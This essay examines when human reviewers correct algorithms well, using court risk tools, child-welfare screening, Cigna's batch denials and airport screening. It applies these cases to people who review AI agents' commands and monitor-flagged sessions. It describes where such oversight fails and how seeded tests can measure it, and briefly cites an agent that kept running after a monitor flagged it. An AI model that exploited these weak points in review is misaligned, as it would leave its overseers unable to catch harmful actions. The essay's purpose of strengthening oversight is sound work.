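Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason judges ignored the tool. Many judges wanted more data at sentencing, and even strong supporters of risk assessment had little use for this version. After years of public protest, the commission had removed the scores from the form, leaving judges with only a suggestion about background reports. Judges already had habits about when to order a report, and in many counties the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, so following the suggestion might have kept a low-risk defendant in jail longer.

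These judges never considered the tool's recommendation, so they did not override it. They still made each decision themselves, as they had before. But when a developer ignores the content of a permission prompt, the quickest way to dismiss the prompt is to approve it, which lets the agent's command run.

### What discretion did in Virginia

Judges in Virginia did respond to a risk tool. In the early 2000s, the state began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending alternatives to jail or prison for those at low risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. Those who narrowly received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, fewer than half of all defendants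 recommended for an alternative received one.

The judges departed from the tool most clearly for young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Young defendants' sentences lengthened by 12% relative to those of older defendants, compared with an estimated 53% under full compliance.

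A judge may accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence is wrong. A researcher who scored these decisions only by how well they predicted crime would count many of the lenient sentences as mistakes. Whether an override was correct depends on what the decision is meant to achieve.

Leniency towards young people had a downside. Stevenson and Doleac report in the 2024 version of their paper that the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Strictly following its recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

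Judges' discretion is harder to defend where they used it differently by race. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across Virginia, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Albright (2023) similarly found that in bail decisions, recommendations for leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

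Research on pretrial detention suggests that some judges override algorithmic recommendations too often. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found smaller racial disparities where judges followed the recommendations more often. They conclude that courts could release more people without affecting public safety if the judges who rarely followed the recommendations did so more often.

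### Ten overrides each

Suppose an algorithm makes a yes-or-no recommendation in 100 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. Two reviewers each override 10 recommendations. Eight of Reviewer A's overrides correct an error, and the other two replace a right answer with a wrong one. Reviewer B corrects two errors and introduces eight.

| | Algorithm's errors left in place | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
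| Algorithm alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reviewer A | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Reviewer B | 18 | 8 | 26 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 10%, so an employer who tracked only that rate would consider them equally independent. Reviewer A removes almost a third of the errors, while the employer would be better off without Reviewer B. If all errors are equally bad, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right.

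The comparison changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the algorithm's 20 errors are harmful commands it would let through, and the reviewers' new errors are harmless commands they block. Reviewer B then stops two harmful commands but blocks eight harmless ones, which is worthwhile if a harmful command does more than four times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. Reviewer A still stops more harmful commands than Reviewer B and blocks fewer harmless ones.

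In most workplaces, nobody knows which overrides were right. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to find out.

### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child welfare hotline takes reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Call screeners gather information about each report and recommend whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. The first version predicted whether a child would be reported again or removed from home within two years. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool displayed that an investigation was mandatory, but a supervisor could still decide against one.

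For more than a year, the software calculated some scores from faulty data. For example, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. If workers had followed the tool blindly, two reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right.

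Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, hotline workers sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and around 30% of the rest. The visits to the families suggest that this was good judgement. Caseworkers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Later fieldwork at the hotline reported that these caseworkers don't see the score, so they were not simply agreeing with a corrected number.

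Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They rejected false alarms more often than correct ones, but still investigated most of the false alarms. They needed a supervisor's approval to reject an alarm, and may have seen an unnecessary visit as a much smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

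The workers did pay some attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have marked as mandatory if it had been working properly. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such reports.

The study has three limits. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the software should have displayed, which doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong about the child. Many of the errors were also small. And some recalculated scores may reflect facts recorded after the call, such as a change in who was suspected of harming the child, which could make the workers' judgement look better than it was. Still, this is some of the best evidence that people can correct an algorithm during ordinary work, because the workers were handling real reports and nobody had planted the errors.

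### A father in jail and a feud between parents

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the hotline to find out how the workers did this. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. The workers often had information that the tool lacked. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because county records linked the child to a father with a worrying history. The call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode the score. In another, they investigated despite a low score because the caller had described a risk from a visiting relative, who was not in the tool's data.

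Workers also asked what explained the records. Several reports about one family can raise the score, but they may come from divorced parents who keep reporting each other. A call screener who had talked to the people involved could recognise such a feud, while the tool counted the reports. Like the lung radiologists who checked unexpected marks against earlier scans, the workers had other evidence to consult.

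The workers had little training in the tool, and most knew hardly anything about how it worked, partly because the county withheld details to stop them from manipulating its inputs. They tried to learn by experimenting, for instance by calculating a score with and without a particular relative. Call screeners also guessed scores in advance as an informal game. The workers could override the tool without understanding it well because they understood the families' situations.

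De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that earlier practice mattered too, since many workers had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) partly supports this. It found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions without the tool. But that alone doesn't show the senior workers were more accurate. They were also more likely to investigate overall, and some of their disagreements with the scores may have come from habit.

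The workers had more time for each decision than most people spend on a permission prompt. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in a total of an hour and a half, or about six minutes per decision, after a call screener had researched the case. Supervisors could reject even a "mandatory" investigation, though some workers felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often.

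The workers' accounts of their independence from the tool were not always reliable. One call screener said the tool had never changed their recommendation. But while a researcher watched, the same screener saw a high score and switched from recommending no investigation to recommending one, although the score was not high enough to require an investigation.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

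Judges' discretion widened some racial gaps, so the hotline workers' discretion might have done the same. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more and no others.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
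|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

In a blog post on the study, the research lab GroupLens (2022) uses figures from an extended analysis and puts the gap for the tool alone at 18 points. The workers' gap was also smaller than the tool's at every other cutoff of 10 or more that Cheng and colleagues tried.

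Most workers thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services and the courts, and corrected for that case by case. Black families in the county have more such contact on average, so these corrections reduced the racial gap, although most workers were not trying to do that. Some workers also deliberately allowed for racial bias in who gets reported.

The workers were less accurate than the tool by the tool's own standard. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. The tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and the workers were right for 46.5%. But the workers mainly tried to judge whether a child was safe at the time, and several considered these outcomes poor measures of abuse. The county's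 decisions also affect the outcomes, since a family that nobody investigates is less likely to lose a child.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, give the tool more of the credit. They call the tool-alone comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never designed the tool to work without people. They instead used data from 2010 to 2020 to compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children shrank by 3.3 percentage points, mostly among the high-risk reports for which the tool recommended an investigation by default. The gap in rates of removal from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. These results don't conflict with Cheng's, but two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool,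 so an independent analysis would be useful.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied what happens when workers are given a tool, while Cheng and colleagues studied what would happen if the tool then decided without them. The tool seems to have made workers more consistent, while the workers kept its larger racial gap from carrying over into decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that, measured by later removals, needless investigations and missed cases both became less common for Black and white children, so the smaller gap did not come from worse decisions, such as overlooking more Black children in danger.

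### Which reviewers of agents can override well?

To override well, a reviewer must disagree more often when the algorithm is wrong than when it is right. The Allegheny workers could do this because they had information the tool lacked, experience interpreting it, a few minutes to use it, and the authority to act on their conclusion. Nobody varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. But overriding well is harder for a reviewer who lacks any of them. For example, someone who has only the algorithm's information has to make better use of it than the algorithm does.

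People who review AI agents meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Reviewer | Independent information | Practice without the agent | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer answering their own agent's prompts | Knows the task and often which files matter | Usually, but not in an unfamiliar language | Seconds, with other work waiting | Can reject any command shown |
| Colleague doing code review | Knows the project and its unwritten rules | Usually | Minutes or more, if the volume of code allows | Can reject the code, but can't undo commands |
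| Employee checking sessions that a monitor has flagged | Full record of the session; may be able to ask whoever set the task | Likely at an AI company | Probably enough for a small number of sessions | Can start an investigation, often after the harm |
| Contractor clearing other people's prompts | Perhaps only the command and the agent's explanation | Varies | Whatever the quota allows | Can reject, but may have to answer for delays |

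The table predicts that experienced colleagues reviewing code will override best, at least when they have time to read it. Developers at permission prompts should do well on the few commands that clash with something they know, such as a request to send files somewhere when the task doesn't require it. Contractors should do worst, even conscientious ones.

Some recent evidence on language models fits these predictions. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers who knew their projects well would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. Testers in Anthropic's experiment worked on code that wasn't theirs and refused few of the dangerous commands, but inattention could explain that equally well. A fairer test would compare reviewers with and without independent information, which neither study does. The rate at which Claude Code users reject plans is less helpful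 because nobody has counted how many of those plans were bad, so the users could resemble either Reviewer A or Reviewer B.

The distinction also matters for employers who want their reviewers to be less passive. If a manager tells a contractor to be more sceptical, the contractor will probably reject more commands. But if the contractor still can't see what is in the folder the agent wants to delete, most of the extra rejections will be guesses, and most of those guesses will be wrong because nearly all commands are harmless.

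## How time, quotas and blame shape the review

A contractor who can't see inside a folder could sometimes ask for access and look. The employer largely determines whether that is worth doing, because it decides how many items are waiting, who is held responsible for a mistake, and who can correct the contractor's record. An employer can therefore demand careful review in the job description while making it a bad choice for the reviewer.

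### Twelve seconds per prompt

The average time a reviewer has for each item is the time available divided by the length of the queue:

seconds per item = hours of reviewing × 3,600 ÷ number of items

Suppose a contractor has seven hours of a shift to clear 2,000 permission prompts, or 12.6 seconds for each. If reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, the contractor can read 1,260 and has to clear the other 740 without reading them properly. In the review chain, P(examined, if shown) can't exceed 63%, no matter how conscientious the contractor is. A target of 300 items an hour has much the same effect, since it leaves 12 seconds per item.

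Reviewers who investigate fall behind fastest, because in the ten minutes it takes to find out what one odd command would do, they could have reviewed about 48 other prompts. The employer can hire more reviewers, send them fewer items or accept a backlog, all of which cost money. An employer who does none of these is in effect choosing to let some items go unread.

### 1.2 seconds per denial at Cigna

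The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check certain medical bills. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said denying 50 claims took ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

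At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At one minute each, they would take 5,000 hours, about two months of full-time work for 15 doctors. One medical director alone denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours every working day would have had about ten seconds for each.

The system saved money partly because nobody did a full review. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small bills. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated this would produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At a few hundred dollars each, full reviews would have cost more than the denials saved.

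Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica doesn't report that their pay or jobs depended on it, so the scorecard doesn't prove there was a quota. But the doctors would have seen their speed every month and heard about their mistakes much less often, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed was himself a physician, and Cigna paid for his $350 vitamin D test only after an outside reviewer overruled the company, seven months after the test.

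Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer public statement, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Patients have already had the treatment when the claim is checked, and their doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. The company added that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

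PxDx, which matches codes against a list, is far simpler than a modern AI system, and some mismatches are probably clerical errors. But the dispute is about the other 6% of claims, and the 94% figure doesn't show whether a doctor examined them.

Politicians and patients have both pursued the matter. ProPublica also reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. The committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, for older and disabled people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. The 80% figure is not an error rate for the PxDx batch denials, because advance approval is a different process and people are more likely to appeal refusals that look wrong.

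Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they were the ones using the software. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let some claims of breach of duty and unfair competition go ahead but dismissed others, including those of three plaintiffs whose bills had not gone through PxDx.

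Drozd was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case, and no trial has tested the facts. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law in handling the plaintiffs' claims and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

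### Code that outruns its readers

The same calculation applies to software teams when agents help them produce code faster than they can read it. Suppose eight developers submit 40 changes a week and a careful review takes 45 minutes. The team spends 30 hours a week on review, or just under four hours per developer. If the company halves the team because agents now do much of the writing, but still expects 40 changes, each developer spends seven and a half hours on review. If the agents also triple the number of changes, each spends 22.5 hours, more than half of a 40-hour week.

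Amazon engineers have described teams cut in half like this one, but the review times are invented. Careful review of unfamiliar code could easily take longer than 45 minutes.

Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey doubted that line-by-line review could keep up with agents, and many found supervising agents mentally demanding even though their overall workload was lighter. The survey recorded impressions, so it doesn't show how many faulty changes got through because nobody had time to read them.

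OpenAI's monitor and Anthropic's automated check address a related problem, the volume of agents' actions. People review only the items that the software passes on, so they have more time for each. A company could instead slow its agents to the speed of its reviewers, but it would lose much of the output it bought the agents for.

### The nearest human takes the blame

Ben Green objected that oversight rules can leave an official responsible for a system that other people chose and built. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people behind it.

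One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had accidentally left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. This blocked the backup supply, and nothing in the control room showed the problem. The operators also had no direct reading of a crucial water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

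Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that concentrating on them leaves out the designers of the control room, the managers who had put up with a clogging filter for weeks, and the regulators who paid little attention to how plants maintained their valves.

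The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed for overriding the automation, and the safety driver in Tempe was blamed for failing to intervene. A reviewer can therefore end up in the crumple zone whether or not they intervene, if the accident is bad enough. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens. The idea also applies less well to people who had real control. A developer who turned off every permission prompt on their own computer is more responsible for a deleted database than a contractor who had twelve seconds to judge the command.

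### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

Few reviewers deal with an accident on that scale. In ordinary work, a reviewer usually gets into less trouble for a wrong approval than for a wrong rejection. A reviewer who approves a harmful command can put some of the blame on the agent that proposed it and any monitor that passed it, and the damage may surface weeks later or never. Blocking a harmless command stops work at once, and everyone knows who stopped it, so the reviewer has to answer for the decision alone.

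This is an argument from incentives rather than an experimental finding, but a small model shows how much it could matter. Let r be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a command is harmful. Let B be the penalty for a needless rejection and H the average penalty for approving something harmful, after allowing for the cases that nobody traces back. A reviewer who wants to avoid penalties rejects a command when r × H is greater than (1 − r) × B, which means when

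r > B ÷ (B + H)

The table sets B at 1 and varies H.

| Whose costs count | H | Reject when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own losses | 99 | 1% |
| A reviewer who shares the blame with the machine | 5 | 17% |
| A reviewer who faces dismissal for any harmful approval | 9,999 | 0.01% |

A reviewer in the second row approves a command that they think has a 10% chance of doing harm, although the employer would want it stopped. The reviewer may have read the command closely and recognised the danger. The review chain fails at its last step, so better training in spotting dangerous commands would not fix it.

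An employer who notices this may reverse the penalty and dismiss anyone who approves a harmful command. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, an unread command carries a 0.1% risk, ten times the limit for the reviewer in the third row. That reviewer is safest rejecting every command that is not almost certainly harmless. At the extreme, the reviewer blocks 999 harmless commands to stop one harmful one. Developers who need the harmless commands will look for a way around the reviewer, such as a broad allow-rule.

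Besides distorting judgement, responsibility may make people more careful. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who said they would accept less autonomy from AI when they were responsible for the outcome. But those developers were describing what they would accept. The looser approvals that developers of safety-critical systems reported to Wu suggest that a sense of responsibility may not extend to each prompt.

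### Who can clear an hour of idle time?

When Amazon's warehouse software records idle time, a manager decides whether the worker's explanation is good enough, so two people with the same gap in their scans can end up with different records. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that the system had recorded an hour of work as a break. The managers believed the worker, who thought this was because they had a decent relationship and said the same error could cause problems for others. Another worker said that managers sometimes accept an explanation and sometimes issue a warning for something that wasn't the worker's fault.

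One worker said that managers often hide hours in the system because a low throughput per hour reflects badly on them. This throughput is the total number of items divided by the total hours worked. If a team handles 16,000 items in 80 hours, its throughput is 200 an hour. A manager who hides eight of those hours raises it to 222 without anyone working faster.

Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers, so these accounts can't show how common the practice is or how managers would explain it. Some edits are clearly fair, such as correcting the record when the software counts a technical fault against a worker. Unlike workers, who rely on their own tricks, managers can change the record openly and with official access.

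The software also misses work that doesn't involve scanning. A worker who trained others had to enter a code by hand, because otherwise the computer would have shown no work. Careful review can also look idle. A contractor who leaves the queue to open a folder, or to ask the person who set the agent's task about its purpose, produces no clicks for several minutes. If a manager has to excuse each gap, the contractor needs the manager's goodwill and could easily lose it by blocking an urgent job. The EU's rules for platform work protect reviewers from punishment for doing their job, but a manager who merely stops excusing gaps would be hard to catch.

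### From messenger to curator in the Dutch police

Reviewers with a strong position can gain influence. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, is based on a 31-month study of a Dutch police department that had introduced a learning algorithm to predict where and when crimes would occur. A group of intelligence officers had the job of translating its predictions for police managers.

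The officers' job was to explain the algorithm's predictions. At first they acted as messengers who listed the predictions and passed them on, with little success. They then tried to interpret the predictions by finding out how the algorithm had arrived at them, but they couldn't. Meanwhile they were learning a great deal about what the police needed. Eventually they became what the researchers call curators, and substituted their own judgement for the algorithm's predictions.

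The Dutch study doesn't show whether this improved policing. The officers may have filtered out useless predictions or replaced good ones with their own habits. The study traces how their role changed but, unlike the Allegheny research, doesn't test the accuracy of their decisions.

Staff who explain a monitor's warnings about AI agents could gain the same kind of influence. Suppose a monitor flags three sessions and an analyst tells the product manager there were "three minor anomalies". The manager hasn't read the sessions and may not know how the monitor works, so they can't easily tell whether "minor" is a sound judgement or the analyst just wants to avoid an argument.

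### Reviewing agents before a release

The predictions below are inferences from insurance, warehouse work and policing, and they apply to any company whose staff review agents shortly before a product ships. Neither OpenAI's use of staff to review flagged sessions nor Anthropic's advice on production changes is evidence that a release deadline has weakened a review at either company.

Suppose a monitor flags 300 sessions in the last two working days before a release, and three reviewers can each spend seven hours a day on them. They have 42 hours, or 8.4 minutes per session. If it takes 20 minutes to follow what an agent did, they can examine only 126 sessions. They will probably sort the other 174 by type and clear similar ones in batches, as Cigna's doctors did. This does little harm if the sessions really are alike. Somebody could also make the monitor less sensitive, which would shrink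 the backlog without anyone reading more sessions.

The deadline also means that a needless rejection hurts the reviewer more. A reviewer who asks for a delay has to defend it to colleagues who have worked on the product for months, and they will remember who raised the concern if it proves unfounded. If the reviewer approves and a problem appears three months later, the monitor, the product team and the managers will all share the blame. Reviewers will therefore tend to approve doubtful cases and attach a note of concern, which gives them some protection if something goes wrong but doesn't stop the release. After a serious public accident, they may instead refer almost every case to a manager for a while.

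Reviewers often depend on the product team to explain an odd session, and some may depend on that team's managers for a promotion. They will probably raise fewer objections than reviewers who report to someone else, though the latter may understand the product less well and raise more mistaken objections.

A company could check these predictions by comparing the share of harmful sessions its reviewers stop in the week before a release with the share they stop in a quiet week. Counting rejections would not be enough, because rejections could also fall if the product team had fixed its worst problems in time.

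## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

To compare how well its reviewers did in a busy week and a quiet one, a company has to know how many harmful sessions they faced and how many they stopped. Ordinary records don't show how many they faced, because a harmful session that everyone missed looks the same in the log as a harmless one.

### Catch rates, false alarms and thresholds

The approval rate doesn't measure how well a reviewer catches errors. If 3% of items are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of the queue, and so does one who rejects 3% at random.

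Telling the two reviewers apart requires both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items a reviewer rejects. The perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 0%, while the random one has a rate of 3% for both. A reviewer whose two rates are equal is not distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed studying oversight of AI with signal detection theory, which researchers also use for rare targets. Its measure of sensitivity, d′, combines the two rates:

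d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Suppose a strict reviewer catches 80% of harmful items with 10% false alarms, and a lenient one catches 60% with 3%. Both have a d′ of about 2.1, so by this measure they are equally able to tell harmful items from harmless ones. The strict reviewer has a lower decision threshold, or criterion. Training the lenient reviewer to spot danger would therefore address the wrong problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about AI overseers, that a single accuracy score can't separate better discernment from more suspicion.

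The better threshold depends on how rare harmful items are and how bad each kind of mistake is, according to the formulas in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). In a queue of 1,000 items with 30 harmful ones, the strict reviewer misses 6 and blocks 97 harmless items, while the lenient one misses 12 and blocks 29. The strict threshold is better if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

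The measure d′ can mislead when some targets are much harder to detect than others. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked airport screeners to flag bags more readily. The screeners' d′ fell, but a measure that allows for targets of very uneven difficulty stayed the same. This second measure gives the strict reviewer 1.88 and the lenient one 1.51, so they no longer look equally able. Harmful agent actions probably vary in how hard they are to detect at least as much as knives and bombs do, so employers should look at the two rates before relying on any formula.

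### Finding the weakest step

A low catch rate doesn't reveal why reviewers miss things. Suppose that 90% of harmful items reach a reviewer, who examines 40% of those, recognises half of the ones examined, and stops 80% of the ones recognised:

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.144

The reviewer stops about 14% of harmful items. Doubling the share examined, from 40% to 80%, would double that figure to 28.8%. The table compares the results of perfecting each factor alone.

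| Factor | Value | Catch rate if this factor were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 0.9 | 16% |
| Examined | 0.4 | 36% |
| Recognised | 0.5 | 29% |
| Stopped | 0.8 | 18% |

The lowest factor leaves the most room for improvement, but raising it may lower another. If reviewers examine twice as many items in the same hours, they will probably read each one less closely. If recognition fell from 0.5 to 0.3 as a result, the catch rate would rise only to about 17%.

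To measure the factors, someone has to follow known errors through the whole process. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. There were 71 such tasks with a usable result:

| What the participant did | Tasks | Share of the previous step |
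|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, so they caught 28 of 71, or 39%. They did worst at choosing what to check. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. Telling these participants to check more often would have achieved little, since nearly all of them were already checking.

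### How to run a seeded test

Anthropic ran a seeded test in which 1,053 testers answered permission prompts. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, found no comparable test of the staff who review what AI monitors flag that anyone had run or published. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated checks, and they propose testing the human reviewers behind such systems in the same way.

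The first step is to choose realistic errors to plant, preferably from past incidents and near misses. Each needs a clear right answer and should resemble ordinary work. A good example might be a command to delete a folder with a dull name that holds the only copy of some records. The errors should also range from easy to hard. Dissanayake's participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, so a tester could produce a high or low catch rate just by choosing easier or harder errors.

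Some of the errors planted to test reviewers should be ones that the software presents as safe. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment that measured people's accuracy separately for each level of confidence the AI expressed. People put in less effort when the AI was confident. An average over all planted errors could therefore hide a much lower catch rate on those the software confidently mislabelled.

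The tester then inserts the seeds into the normal queue at random times, in a form that can't do damage. For a command, the tester can alter only the text on the reviewer's screen. For code, the system can block the merge even if the reviewer approves the change. Someone outside the team keeps the list of seeds. Pistillo and colleagues suggest placing seeds among the agents' activity before it reaches the monitor, so that an error the monitor fails to flag also counts as a miss.

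The tester should record whether the reviewer stopped each planted error and when. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The tester also needs to measure the false alarm rate by having someone re-examine a sample of the ordinary items that reviewers rejected.

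Reviewers should learn how they did on the seeded errors, but not on every ordinary item, because constant confirmation that nothing was wrong can make them more willing to approve.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have used seeded tests for at least two decades. In threat image projection, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores are too low, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

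Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean someone would find 90% of real weapons.

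Telling good screeners from bad ones took many tests. With about 100 tests per person, about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, and the rest was noise. That is good enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect one person, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, which took between 159 and 324 tests per screener. The number needed grew over the four years because average scores rose above 90%, leaving little room for differences. Screeners may have become better at the job or more familiar with the images, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

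Many of the images also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that removing one common flaw, poor alignment with the other items, would raise the miss rate by 6.5 percentage points for the affected images, but only by about one point across all images, from 11.7% to 12.8%. Imperfect images can still be useful, at least if most of them look right.

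### What 24 catches out of 30 can show

Few employers will have 1.2 million tests. Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 seeds, which is 80%. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 63% to 90%. A colleague who caught 19 of 30, or 63%, has a range of 46% to 78%. The ranges overlap so much that ranking these reviewers or paying one a bonus would mostly reward luck. Even someone who caught all 30 could have a true rate as low as 89%.

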